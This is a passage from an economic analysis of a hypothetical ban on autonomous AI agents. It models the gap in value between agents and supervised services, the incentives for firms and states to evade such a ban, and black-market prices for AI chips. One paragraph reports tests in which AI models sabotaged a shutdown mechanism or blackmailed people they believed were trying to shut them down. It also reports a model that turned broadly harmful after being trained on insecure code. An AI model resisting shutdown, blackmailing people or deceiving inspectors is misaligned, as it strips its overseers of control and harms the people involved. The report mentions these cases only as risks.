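Newer studies confirm that society gains far more than the innovator, but they disagree about how much. In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) estimated that additional research by American companies returned about 58% a year to society and 14% to the company that paid for it, which would put the innovator's share at about a quarter. The true share may well be lower, because they looked at effects among firms, which probably leaves out much of what customers gain.

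*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, 2020) compares the cost of all research with its benefits. If each year's research costs a country 2.7% of its output and makes it permanently 1.8% richer, the benefit at a 5% discount rate is worth 36% of a year's output, or about $13 per dollar spent. This calculation credits research with all growth in income per person. Crediting it with only Epoch AI's 0.4 percentage points would still give a return of about $3 per dollar.

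The same method shows how far apart the social and private value gaps can be. Suppose, as a guess, that agents doubled research's contribution to American growth from the 0.4 percentage points that services could sustain to 0.8. Each year of their research would add about $120 billion to every later year's output, a present value of $2.4 trillion. At Nordhaus's 2.2%, innovators would keep about $53 billion of that, before paying for the computers. At Lucking and colleagues' ratio, they would keep roughly ten times as much. Research agents could therefore be worth far more to society than agents that do office work, yet be less tempting to run illegally.

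An AI company may keep more of a discovery's value than the average innovator does, because it can use the discovery in its own models without publishing it. Anthropic told METR that it made its redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is evidence that AI discoveries are valuable to rivals and that a company can keep some of them secret for a while.

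### Why a state keeps more

A government can count benefits that a company never receives. If the new glue makes every American furniture maker more productive, the inventor gets only its own profit, but all the gains stay in the United States and the government taxes them. American taxes equal roughly a quarter of national output, so the $2.4 trillion above would bring in about $600 billion, some 11 times what innovators would keep at Nordhaus's rate. A state can also use research without selling anything, for example to break a rival's codes or design better weapons.

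A country's share of the benefit from its own discoveries depends on its size and on how fast ideas cross borders. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if an American discovery spread everywhere at once, roughly three-quarters of the benefit would go abroad. For a country with 1% of world output, 99% would go abroad, and it would receive 1% of the benefit from other countries' discoveries without breaking the ban. States therefore have the strongest reason to run illegal research agents when they can keep the results secret or when being first brings a lasting military or industrial lead.

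AI research may offer such a lead, but rivals could quickly copy the discoveries. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. A government that expects its discoveries to be stolen has less to gain from breaking the ban, and one that expects to steal rivals' discoveries has less need to run its own research agents.

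## A whole-economy comparison of assistive and autonomous AI

The most direct published estimate of how much more autonomous AI would add to a whole economy than assistive AI comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) simulates one economy in which AI only assists people and another in which AI can replace them. By 2045, the economy with autonomous AI was 3.55 times as large on average. A few extreme simulations produced most of that difference, and in a typical simulation it was about 65% larger.

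Sytsma calls the two scenarios Tool World and Agent World. In Tool World, AI makes people more productive but never works without them. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as a person, and firms can run as many copies as their computers can support. He presents these as extremes rather than predictions. He uses them to quantify the dispute between Gwern, who expects agents to outperform tools, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who favours powerful tools that people control.

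### How the model works

Both worlds start in 2025 with the same people, machines and technology. In Tool World, output is

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

where K is capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and α is capital's share of income, set at 0.35. In Agent World, agents join the workforce:

Y = K^α × (A × (L + ω × N))^(1 − α)

N is the number of agents, and ω (omega) is the number of human workers that one agent can replace. If there are as many agents as human workers and ω is 1, the workforce doubles. Output rises by 57% at once, and it doubles once the number of machines in the economy has also doubled.

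The number of agents depends on computing power:

N = χ × C

where C is the stock of computing power and χ (chi) is the number of agents that one unit can support. The unit is a petaFLOP-day, the work of a computer that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day. Sytsma assumes that an agent needs between 100 and 100,000 of these. On one estimate of the human brain's speed, a full working year comes to about 87, so his most efficient agents are roughly as efficient as that estimate and his least efficient are about a thousand times worse.

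Computing gets 15% cheaper every year, so by 2045 a dollar buys about 26 times as much of it. After a "takeoff" year, agents can also replicate themselves, which Sytsma represents by letting χ rise as the price of computing P falls:

χ = χ₀ × (P in 2025 / P)^η

A dollar supports about 36 times as many agents in 2045 as in 2025 if η (eta) is 0.1, and about 670 times as many if η is 1.

AI also affects research. Sytsma uses the idea-production equation from the previous section with λ at 1 and β at 0.55, so doubling research effort doubles the growth rate of technology. In Tool World, research effort is

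R = (1 + ψ_tool) × H

where H is the number of human researchers and ψ_tool (psi) is the boost that each gets from AI. In Agent World it is

R = H + ψ_agent × N_R

where N_R is the number of research agents and ψ_agent is the number of human researchers that each can replace.

Growth in Tool World depends on the number of people, which rises slowly. In Agent World, firms spend part of their output on computers that run agents, and the agents produce more output. Once agents do most of the work, doubling the machines and the agents nearly doubles output, even if the population stays the same.

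Sytsma grades the evidence for each input himself, and the inputs that describe agents have the least support.

| Input | Range | Sytsma's view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output saved and invested | 20–30% | Well established |
| Boost from AI tools to a researcher (ψ_tool) | 10–90% | Limited |
| Share of output invested in computing | 0.3–10% | Limited |
| Human workers replaced by one agent (ω) | 1–10 | Highly speculative |
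| Human researchers replaced by one agent (ψ_agent) | 1–20 | Highly speculative |
| Agents per petaFLOP-day (χ) | 0.00001–0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Takeoff year | 2026–2030 | Pure speculation |
| Effect of cheaper computing on replication (η) | 0.1–1 | Pure speculation |

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, each with a different random combination of inputs.

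| Scenario | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year | Mean output in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00× |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03× |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68× |

Dividing 3.68 by 1.03 gives roughly the headline ratio of 3.55. But a mean can be far from a typical result. If Agent World grows at its median rate of 4.6% for twenty years and Tool World at 2.0%, the ratio is

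(1.046 / 1.020)^20 ≈ 1.65

Rare runs with explosive growth account for the rest. For example, if 95 of 100 runs ended with a ratio of 1.65 and the other five with a ratio of 40, the mean would be about 3.6. In some of Sytsma's runs, Agent World's output was several orders of magnitude above Tool World's.

In most runs, the 65% gap in Agent World's favor starts to open only after 10 to 15 years. If the model is right, a ban on agents would cost the economy little until the late 2030s and a great deal after that.

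The size of the gap depended most on the number of agents per unit of computing and the share of output invested in computing. Both affect how many agents the economy can run. The first ranges over a factor of 1,000 and the second over a factor of about 33, which helps explain why the results vary so much.

Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, though only by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Agents in these runs were few and inefficient. The result probably comes from an omission in the equations, which give human researchers in Agent World no boost from AI tools, even though they could use the same tools as researchers in Tool World. If the equations included that boost, Agent World would probably almost never grow more slowly.

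### The 90% research threshold

Sytsma also grouped the runs by the share of researchers who were agents. When agents made up less than a quarter, Agent World grew only slightly faster than Tool World. When they made up 90% or more, Agent World was growing far faster by 2045, though the report variously gives the gap as more than 15, at least 25 and more than 30 percentage points a year. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption of research agents may bring only a fraction of the benefits of full adoption.

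He attributes this to ideas getting harder to find as knowledge grows. In the runs with at least 90% agents, the growth rate of technology fell below its starting level around 2040. It recovered after 2042, when there were enough agents to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and reached 1.4 times its starting level by 2045.

Much of the apparent threshold may come from measuring agents as a share. Suppose agents and human researchers are equally productive, and the number of humans is fixed. Raising the agents' share from 10% to 50% increases total research effort by 80%, but raising it from 50% to 90% multiplies effort by five. The "90% or more" group also includes economies where the share is 99.9%, which means 999 agents for every human. Growth would therefore seem to jump near 90% even if every additional agent contributed as much as the one before.

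Research also can't account for all of the faster growth in that group. Technology roughly quadrupled over the twenty years, averaging about 7% growth a year, well below the growth advantage of 25 or 30 percentage points. Most of the difference probably comes from the huge number of agents doing ordinary work in the same runs. In this model, a ban that exempted research agents could therefore still eliminate much of the gain.

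Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also expects large gains only once AI has automated the vast majority of tasks, but he attributes the delay to bottlenecks. Sytsma's threshold is not independent evidence for Jones's argument, because it comes from a production function without bottlenecks.

### What the benefits of a ban would have to be worth

If agents would make the economy so much larger, giving them up makes sense only if Tool World has other benefits, such as safety. Sytsma calculated how large those benefits would have to be. He added up each run's output through 2045, discounting later years by 8% a year, and then allowed for the planner's attitude to risk with a standard formula:

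u = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where c is the discounted output, u is how much the planner values it and γ (gamma) measures dislike of risk. When γ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of c. He then found the percentage by which Tool World's output would have to rise for the planner to be indifferent between the two worlds.

The table also converts each total into a constant yearly amount. At a discount rate of 8%, twenty equal yearly payments are worth about 9.8 times one payment, so a total of 1.2 times GDP corresponds to about 12% of GDP a year.

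| Dislike of risk (γ) | Required rise in Tool World's output | Total, as a multiple of 2025 GDP | Equal yearly amount, as a share of 2025 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 2.8 | 29% |
| 1 | 21% | 2.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 18% | 2.2 | 22% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.7 | 17% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.2 | 12% |

A risk-averse planner needs less compensation because much of Agent World's advantage comes from a few runs with very large gains, and such a planner gives little weight to a small chance of great wealth.

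Sytsma considers even 1.2 times GDP a fairly low bar, since preventing a catastrophe could easily be worth more. But the yearly cost of 12 to 29% of GDP is very large. In an American economy of about $30 trillion, it comes to $3.7 trillion to $8.6 trillion, or roughly 9 to 20 times the higher estimate of $420 billion for agents doing people's work. Sytsma's figures are larger mainly because the agents can do every job, while in the $420 billion estimate, they only double the fairly small number of tasks worth automating.

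The calculation also spreads the gap into equal yearly amounts. The actual gap would be much smaller than 12% of GDP in the first years and much larger by 2045. According to a rougher calculation in the same report, the required benefit would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times 2025 GDP if the difference in growth continued after 2045.

### The value of an earlier takeoff

Sytsma also estimated the value of reaching takeoff, when agents can begin to replicate themselves, one year sooner. His median estimate was about 60% of 2025 GDP at a discount rate of 8%. 5% of runs gave 20% or less, and another 5% gave 380% or more. He divides the median by twelve to value each month sooner at about 5% of GDP, or $1.4 trillion for the United States.

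The method overstates the value of speed. For each year from just before takeoff, Sytsma subtracts that year's output from the next year's, then adds up the discounted differences. This moves the whole economy forward by a year, including growth unrelated to agents. With takeoff set at 2028, the same calculation would give about 20% of GDP for an economy that grew at 2% a year and never had agents. Ordinary growth therefore accounts for about a third of the median estimate, and an earlier takeoff is worth closer to 40% of GDP.

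That is still about $12 trillion for the United States, so a government that believed the model would have a strong reason to hurry. But Sytsma's comparison of delaying agents with giving them up is less convincing. He calculates that a 24-month delay, at 5% of GDP a month, would cost 1.2 times GDP, as much as a very cautious planner would lose by giving up agents until 2045. Two years without agents can't really cost as much as twenty. The figures match because the first uses the median value of speed, which includes ordinary growth, and the second uses the value to a planner who strongly dislikes risk.

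### How the assumptions change the gap

The most important assumption for a ban is that AI tools help only researchers. In Tool World's production function, the furniture company's purchasing manager gets no more done with AI than without it. In 2045, Tool World is therefore only 3% richer than an economy with no AI, even though companies already pay large sums for supervised AI. The assumption makes the economic gap between assistive and autonomous AI too wide.

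Other forecasts suggest how much this comparison overstates the gap between Tool World and Agent World. According to Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, several of them are close to Goldman Sachs's 1.5 percentage points a year. If supervised services added that much to Tool World's growth for ten years, and Agent World stayed the same, the typical gap in 2045 would fall from 65% to about 43%. Agent World would probably get some of these gains too, so the gap may shrink by less.

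Sytsma also sets a low limit on how much tools can speed up research. With a boost of at most 90%, each result still takes a researcher at least 53% of the original time. Bounded services could speed up research much more if people only had to direct and check the work. If those tasks took 10% of the original time, Amdahl's law would allow up to a tenfold speed-up. Lifland and colleagues' estimate for Anthropic, a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, is already close to Sytsma's 1.9-fold limit for 2045, although most fields are harder to speed up than AI research. Raising the limit would narrow the gap further.

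In Agent World, Sytsma assumes that agents are perfect substitutes for people, including in physical work. Infinitely many agents would then produce infinite output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) instead allow for bottlenecks in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, setting σ, the ease of replacing one task with another, at 0.3. They put cognitive work at a third of the economy and find that if AI did all of it with infinite productivity, output would rise by only 18%. That figure leaves out the effect of faster research. It also covers all AI, so agents could account for only part of it. Sytsma acknowledges that studies of current AI mostly find that it complements human workers, and that Agent World would grow much more slowly if this remained true.

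The gap could still be large despite bottlenecks. When Jones and Tonetti assumed that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth in their model approached 10% a year by 2040. Income in the model became infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people.

The research equation probably also widens the gap. With λ at 1, a hundred times as many equally good researchers make technology grow a hundred times as fast, but with λ at 0.5 they would make it grow only ten times as fast. Sytsma may also understate how quickly ideas get harder to find. His value for β implies that when technology doubles, the same research effort produces 32% less growth. Jones and Tonetti draw on the same study, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, but their value implies 88% less. The two figures are not fully comparable, because in Jones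 and Tonetti's model an increase in ideas improves machines more than proportionally.

Sytsma assumes that people have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their owners want. His agents cause no disasters and waste no computing power on aims of their own. Even a modest risk of disaster could reverse his result. For the planner with γ at 0.5, the advantage of Agent World disappears if it brings a 10% chance of losing all output from the start. With γ at 1 or more, any such chance, however small, makes Agent World the worse choice under the formula. This calculation counts only lost output and puts no separate value on human lives.

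He also leaves out several ordinary problems. In the model, workers who lose their jobs to agents find other useful work, and no political backlash slows adoption. The model also doesn't directly limit the electricity supply, although agents outnumber people by thousands to one in some runs. Including these problems would reduce Agent World's output more than Tool World's.

Some assumptions may instead understate the gap. Sytsma assumes that the number of agents a computer can run rises only as computing gets cheaper, with no separate allowance for better software. Epoch AI put recent gains in AI software efficiency at three- to fourfold a year. At threefold a year, the least efficient agents in Sytsma's range would catch up with the most efficient in just over six years. Faster gains in software efficiency would make the gap wider and make it appear sooner. Agents could also be more than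 ten times as productive as people.

On balance, the model probably overstates how much agents would add to a world of well-supervised services, because it has the services do so little. Its results also depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, which are guesses. Running 10,000 simulations instead of 1,000 would only make the average more precise, because the ranges would stay the same.

### Why autonomy puts idle computers to work

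In an independent theoretical model, autonomy also raises output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) describes an economy in which people try to solve problems of varying difficulty. Those who know less do routine work and pass the hard problems to experts. An AI's knowledge level is the share of problems it can solve, so an AI at level 0.85 can solve 85% of them. Autonomous AI can work on problems alone or advise people, while non-autonomous AI can only advise.

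Output is always higher with autonomous AI, because the economy has more computing power than people can use for advice. Under a ban on autonomous AI, the surplus sits idle and the price of computing falls to zero. Without the ban, each unit of computing can earn as much as a person with the same knowledge working alone. In a services world with such a surplus, someone who secretly ran agents on spare computers could get the computing almost for free and sell what the agents produced.

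Ide and Talamàs show who would gain from autonomy, though they do not estimate the size of the gap. The most knowledgeable people do better with autonomous AI, because it does routine work for them and they can concentrate on the problems it can't solve. The least knowledgeable do better with AI that only advises, because it helps them without competing for their jobs. A ban on agents would therefore hurt experts the most, and some other workers would be better off under it.

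An AI that can only advise is still a weaker product than a bounded service. It could tell the purchasing manager which supplier to choose, but it couldn't compare fifty quotes and draft the order for approval. Sytsma's Tool World has much the same weakness. Both models compare AI that does the work with AI that helps a person do it, whereas the ban would separate work that a person has approved from work that nobody has approved. The value gap depends mainly on the cost of that approval, which neither model includes.

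### If one country adopts agents alone

Sytsma's 2025 model has only one economy. He notes that a country that allowed agents could grow far faster than one that did not, with large effects on global power. But he did not model trade, war or the spread of technology, so his results can't show whether the country without agents would catch up by importing what they produce or fall behind permanently.

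Sytsma took up part of this question a year later in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), which simulated a leader and a follower. The leader starts with an advantage in AI that lasts between three months and two years. In 39 to 62% of runs, depending on how long the advantage lasts and how quickly investment responds, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. That requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. The two returned towards parity in only about 20% of runs.

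These percentages depend heavily on one assumption, about whether a lead in AI quality helps extend itself, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew this input evenly from a range in which about five-eighths of the values make a lead grow. Roughly 78% of the runs with those values reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the others.

The follower in this model also has AI that can replace workers. A country that obeyed a ban while its rival cheated would start further behind, although it could respond by lifting its own ban or trying to slow the rival down. Sytsma tested strong restrictions on the leader's access to computing and ability to expand, imposed once its income was five times the follower's. They prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases where the lead was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12% of the cases where it was. Imposing the restrictions earlier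 raised the 12% to about 25%.

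## How much of the value one evader could keep

How much someone would gain by breaking a ban on agents depends heavily on how many others break it. If everyone used agents, competition would force sellers to pass nearly all of the savings on to customers. If almost everyone obeyed the ban, prices would stay at the cost of providing services without agents, and the few who cheated would keep most of what they saved.

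### From one evader to a hundred

Suppose a firm prepares customs declarations for imported timber. With legal services and a person to review the result, each declaration costs $60. An agent can prepare and file it for $10, and hiding the agent adds another $15. The firm handles 100,000 declarations a year and charges $60, like its competitors. Its gain is

number of tasks × (price − cost of the agent − cost of hiding)

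which comes to 100,000 × ($60 − $10 − $15), or $3.5 million a year.

If agents were legal, the firm would not have to hide anything, but its competitors would use agents too. The price would fall towards $10. Importers would save about $50 on each declaration, and the firm would earn no more than before.

Dividing the value gap by the number of evaders overstates what each could gain, because it ignores how much of the market each can serve and how competition among them lowers the price. If importers need 10.1 million declarations a year, the value gap is $505 million. A lone evader that can serve about 1% of the market would gain only $3.5 million of it. With 101 such evaders, division would give each $5 million, but together they could serve the whole market, so they would compete the price down to their own cost of $25 per declaration and gain nothing. The table shows the cases in between,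 assuming that each additional evader lowers the price evaders can charge by 35 cents.

| Evaders | Price | Gain for each | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 21 | $53.00 | $2.8 million | $59 million |
| 51 | $42.50 | $1.75 million | $89 million |
| 81 | $32.00 | $700,000 | $57 million |
| 101 | $25.00 | $0 | $0 |

The steady fall in price is a simplification. If evaders can't expand, the price might stay close to $60 until they could serve nearly every customer, and then collapse.

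Economists have described the same process in tax evasion. *Who Benefits from Tax Evasion?* (Alm and Finlay, 2013) gives the example of house cleaners who don't report their income. Others enter the trade, the price of cleaning falls, and the households that hire cleaners end up with some of the unpaid tax. If entry is completely free, the evaders may hardly benefit. *How Do Tax Evasion Opportunities Affect Prices?* (Doerrenberg and Duncan, 2025) found that prices in laboratory markets were lower when sellers had a chance to evade a tax.

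The evader may still keep most of the money. *Tax evasion, market adjustments, and income distribution* (Alm and Kasper, 2020) describes a simulated economy in which a tax-evading household kept 75 to 78% of its initial gain after other people had moved into untaxed work. Evaders using agents could keep less, because software is easy to copy and agents could therefore spread faster than untaxed work, though fear of punishment would slow that spread and leave evaders with more.

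### The reward for breaking a successful ban

If the authorities shut down 60 of 81 evaders, the price in the table rises from $32 to $53, and each of the remaining 21 earns $2.8 million instead of $700,000. Shutting down evaders therefore raises the reward for breaking the ban, and a penalty that was just large enough to discourage the 82nd evader is now much too small.

Customers can always buy the legal service for $60, so the lone evader can gain at most $3.5 million at this scale, even under a perfectly enforced ban. This limit would not apply if the banned service had no good legal substitute.

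Evidence from another kind of lawbreaking complicates this. In *Does employing undocumented workers give firms a competitive advantage?*, Brown, Hotchkiss and Quispe-Agnoli (2012) found that employing undocumented workers reduced the risk of going out of business by 19% on average for firms in the US state of Georgia. The advantage grew as more firms in the industry did it. In an earlier version, Brown, Hotchkiss and Quispe-Agnoli (2008) also found that firms were more likely to employ undocumented workers if their competitors did.

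The two patterns are compatible because newcomers and existing firms have different alternatives. A newcomer who stays out of the customs business earns nothing from it, so entering to cheat becomes less attractive as the price falls. An existing firm that obeys the law loses $7 on every declaration once the price is $53. If it cheated, it would make a profit of $28 instead. That is a gain of $35, the same as when the price was $60. A firm that can't easily leave the industry therefore has as much incentive to cheat as before, and its losses may make it more desperate. Cheating may also seem safer when many others do it.

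A ban that most firms obey could therefore still fail, because a few people can get rich by breaking it. If evasion is widespread, honest firms may have to cheat or close. More competition doesn't reliably reduce evasion. *Tax Evasion and Competition* (2007), a theoretical paper, concludes that tax evasion rises when entering a market becomes cheaper but falls when customers become more sensitive to price.

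### Better services and costlier hiding

The next table keeps the lone evader at 100,000 declarations and varies the other costs.

| Price of legal services | Hiding costs $5 a task | Hiding costs $15 | Hiding costs $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $8.5 million | $7.5 million | $6 million |
| $60 | $4.5 million | $3.5 million | $2 million |
| $40 | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | $0 |
| $25 | $1 million | $0 | Loss of $1.5 million |

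Cutting the price of lawful services by a third, from $60 to $40, reduces the evader's gain by 57%. Better tools for human reviewers could lower the price this much, which would weaken the incentive to evade even for people who are sure they will never be caught. A stricter review requirement that raised the price to $100 would more than double the gain.

Cheaper agents make less difference. Even if the agent cost nothing to run, the gain would rise only from $3.5 million to $4.5 million. At these prices, most of the incentive to cheat comes from the expense of the legal alternative.

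### What an evader loses by working in secret

Large operations are harder to hide, which limits how far an evader can profitably grow. The simple formula leaves this out, so it implies that an evader should grow as large as possible. Suppose the cost of hiding rises by $5 a declaration for every extra 100,000 declarations a year. The evader then earns the most, $8 million, by handling 400,000 a year. At 800,000, hiding costs $50 a declaration, which cancels the whole gain. The rising cost of hiding keeps each evader small compared with a legal company that had the same technology.

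An evader is also less able to rely on the law. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that markets depend on contracts, registered firms and legal identities, and that comparable arrangements for AI agents don't yet exist. A country that banned agents would have no reason to create these arrangements. An illegal agent would have to act in its owner's name, which becomes a problem when there is a dispute. If a customer sues over a mistaken declaration, the firm may have to explain how one employee approved 900 declarations overnight. The firm might settle even a weak claim to avoid answering.

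This firm could more than double in size without outside investors or borrowing, because its yearly profit of $3.5 million would pay for another 140,000 declarations at $25 each. Investors would matter much more to someone who had to train a new model or build a data centre. The customs firm would be hard to sell, though, because an evader can't show a buyer how it makes its money. A legal firm with the same profit would be worth $35 million if buyers paid ten times yearly profit.

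The agent itself may also be a risk to the evader. Hadfield and Koh stress that people can't be sure what an AI system is optimising, even when they chose its goal. They cite tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and an Anthropic model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. The owner of an illegal agent is unusually vulnerable to blackmail because the agent has a record of the crime.

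Trying to make the agent secretive could add to the danger. In another experiment that Hadfield and Koh describe, a model trained to write insecure computer code also began suggesting murder as a solution to marital trouble. Training a model to deceive inspectors might likewise change its behaviour in unintended ways. A 5% chance each year that the agent costs its owner $20 million would cut the expected gain from $3.5 million to $2.5 million.

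### Individuals and firms

An individual can hide the use of an agent more cheaply than a firm can, but can't plausibly sell as much work. Suppose a customs broker could review 4,000 declarations a year unaided. A broker who works alone and secretly has an agent review them might spend only $5 per declaration on hiding it, and gain $180,000 a year and a good deal of free time. If the same broker filed 100,000 declarations a year, customers or inspectors would wonder how one person could review so many.

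Some individuals could profit from an illegal agent without selling any work. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites preliminary evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Someone with the only illegal agent in a housing market might therefore buy a home for less, at the seller's expense. But this evidence is about the assistants' capability, and a ban might allow equally capable services as long as a person approved the offers. The agent would then have an advantage only where speed or persistence affected the price.

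A firm can plausibly account for much more work than an individual can. To handle 100,000 declarations, it needs about 25 brokers who appear to review them, and paying each $60,000 would use up the entire $1.5 million the firm spends on hiding. The brokers know, or will soon guess, that an agent is doing the work, and any of them could report it. A firm can therefore gain more than an individual, but it depends on more people staying silent. If it used its agent for research, most of the benefit would go to others, since innovators usually keep only a small share of the value of their discoveries.

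### States

A state doesn't have to fear its own police and, as with research, it can gain from an agent without selling anything. Its reward could include control over how other countries use AI. In game-theory models of an AI race, this reward is the difference between winning and losing, which can be far smaller than the technology's total value.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries, each of which can develop advanced AI at a normal pace or speed up by taking less care. If the other country keeps to the normal pace, speeding up pays when

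(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Here A is the value of finishing first, B is the value of finishing second, x is the chance that a careful country beats a hasty one, and c is the expected harm to both countries from haste. Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20%. The gain from speeding up is then 0.3 × 60, or 18, even though the technology is worth 100 to the winner. If c is 25, neither country has a reason to speed up first.

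But once one country speeds up, both face the harm whatever the second country does. The second country then does better by speeding up too, however large c is. Fear of disaster can therefore stop a country from cheating first but not from copying a rival, so a false suspicion that a rival has cheated could be enough to start a race.

Abraham and colleagues do not model secrecy, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) does, for two states that have agreed to pause. In Gan's example, a secret advance that the other state fails to answer is worth 3.2, a pause that both respect is worth 2.5, and an open race is worth 1.0. A state therefore gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if its cheating starts a race. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of being discovered in time for the other state to respond would be enough to deter it. A law-abiding firm in a competitive market has no benefit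 comparable to that of the shared pause to lose. Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the argument, and no evidence shows how much states value control.

This kind of cheating gets quicker the longer a pause lasts. At the start of Gan's pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Two years in, it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries would have kept adding chips. This resembles the rising reward for firms, although the cause is more chips rather than a high price.

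Overtaking a paused rival may not be decisive, though. In Gan's calibration, if the leader doesn't notice the cheating and restarts on schedule after 36 months, it still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, because its research is much faster. The cheater wins only if it can do something important with its temporary lead.

The state that is behind may be the most tempted to evade a ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds conditions under which the leader pauses for fear of a catastrophe while the weaker state races, because the leader's pause gives it a small chance to win. This case, which the paper calls "Subversion", disappears if the weaker state thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

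Rivals can reduce the gain further by responding. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China and finds that cooperation would bring the most growth, but that each has an incentive to sabotage the other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a state may gain less by defecting first when an agreement is based on verification, even though such an agreement is easy to leave suddenly. This is probably because the other state can leave just as quickly.

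### Why chips may be for sale and agents may not

The customs firm's clients buy declarations and never need to know that an agent prepared them. An evader can therefore earn money from an agent without offering the agent itself to anyone. A drug dealer, by contrast, has to find customers who will knowingly buy an illegal product.

Selling copies of the agent would also bring in money. A second firm could earn almost $3.5 million a year with a copy, while the extra competition would cost the original owner only about $35,000. But the buyer could make and sell more copies, and after a hundred sales no gain would be left. Every buyer would also be a potential witness. Buyers would have trouble judging the agent without trying it, but anyone allowed to try a full copy might keep it. If the agent runs on a model that anyone can download, there may be little to sell.

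Chips are much easier to trade. A buyer can test a chip but can't copy it, and the seller can't keep it after handing it over. Evaders would want chips because computing power limits how many agents they can run. A black market in chips could therefore develop under a ban while almost nobody openly sold agents.

That would happen only if the law restricted chips as well. If anyone may buy them to run legal services, an evader can buy them from an ordinary shop and misuse them. If the law restricts them and the customs firm needs ten, it could pay up to an extra $350,000 a year for each before its gain disappeared. Competing smugglers would charge much less, so the price of a smuggled chip could greatly understate what an agent earns.

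Some trade in agents might continue in disguise. A supplier could offer the furniture company a purchasing service with human approval, charge the normal legal price and secretly let an agent do everything. The furniture company might not know it was buying an illegal product, and investigators looking for a black-market price would find only an ordinary invoice.

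## What black-market prices for restricted AI show

In late November 2026, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 AI chips cost five to seven times as much in China as in the United States. American law forbids selling these chips to Chinese companies, but many get there anyway. No country has yet banned autonomous agents, so the trade in chips is the best evidence of what people will pay for AI they aren't allowed to have. The closest evidence about AI software comes from blocks on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which people evaded at almost no cost.

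### What a premium measures

The black-market premium is the illegal price of a good divided by its legal price elsewhere at the same time. Part of it covers the seller's costs and risks. The lowest price a smuggler will accept is roughly

(c + r) / (1 − q)

where c is the cost of buying and transporting a server, r is what the smuggler wants for risking prison and q is the share of servers that the authorities seize. Suppose c is $600,000, r is $120,000 and q is 10%. The smuggler will then sell for $800,000. If the legal price is $550,000, the premium is about 1.5.

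If many smugglers will work on these terms, competition keeps the price near $800,000. But if only a few servers get through, buyers bid against each other and the price might reach $3 million. The extra $2.2 million comes from scarcity and goes to whoever can still deliver. The same premium can therefore occur in a market with cautious smugglers and plenty of goods or in one with bold smugglers and very few goods.

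The price is also a minimum for what the goods are worth to their buyers. If a server costs $3 million, and three companies would pay up to $5 million, $3.5 million and $2 million for one, the first two buy. The price doesn't show that the first would have paid $2 million more. The third company doesn't buy, which shows that a server is worth less than $3 million to it, given what it could rent or buy instead.

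Smuggled servers are also worse than legal ones, because Nvidia doesn't repair or support them and their owners risk American sanctions. Buyers would presumably have paid even more for the same machine with a warranty.

### Five times the price in a year

Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters on April 30, 2026 that the price of a B300 server in China had nearly doubled, from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 7 million. In the version of the story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, their sources put the American price at $550,000, up from $500,000.

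The Financial Times later found a price of more than 8 million yuan, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the price had reached $2.8 million by early November. On November 25, The Washington Post reported prices of $3 million to $3.4 million, up from $2 million two months earlier. *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) relays these figures and cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, for an American price of $500,000 to $600,000.

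| Date | Price in China | American price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1× |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8× |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) | $400,000 to $550,000 | 2.0× to 2.8× |
| September 2026 | $2 million | $500,000 to $600,000 (November's price) | 3.3× to 4.0× |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 4.7× to 5.6× |
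| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 5.0× to 6.8× |

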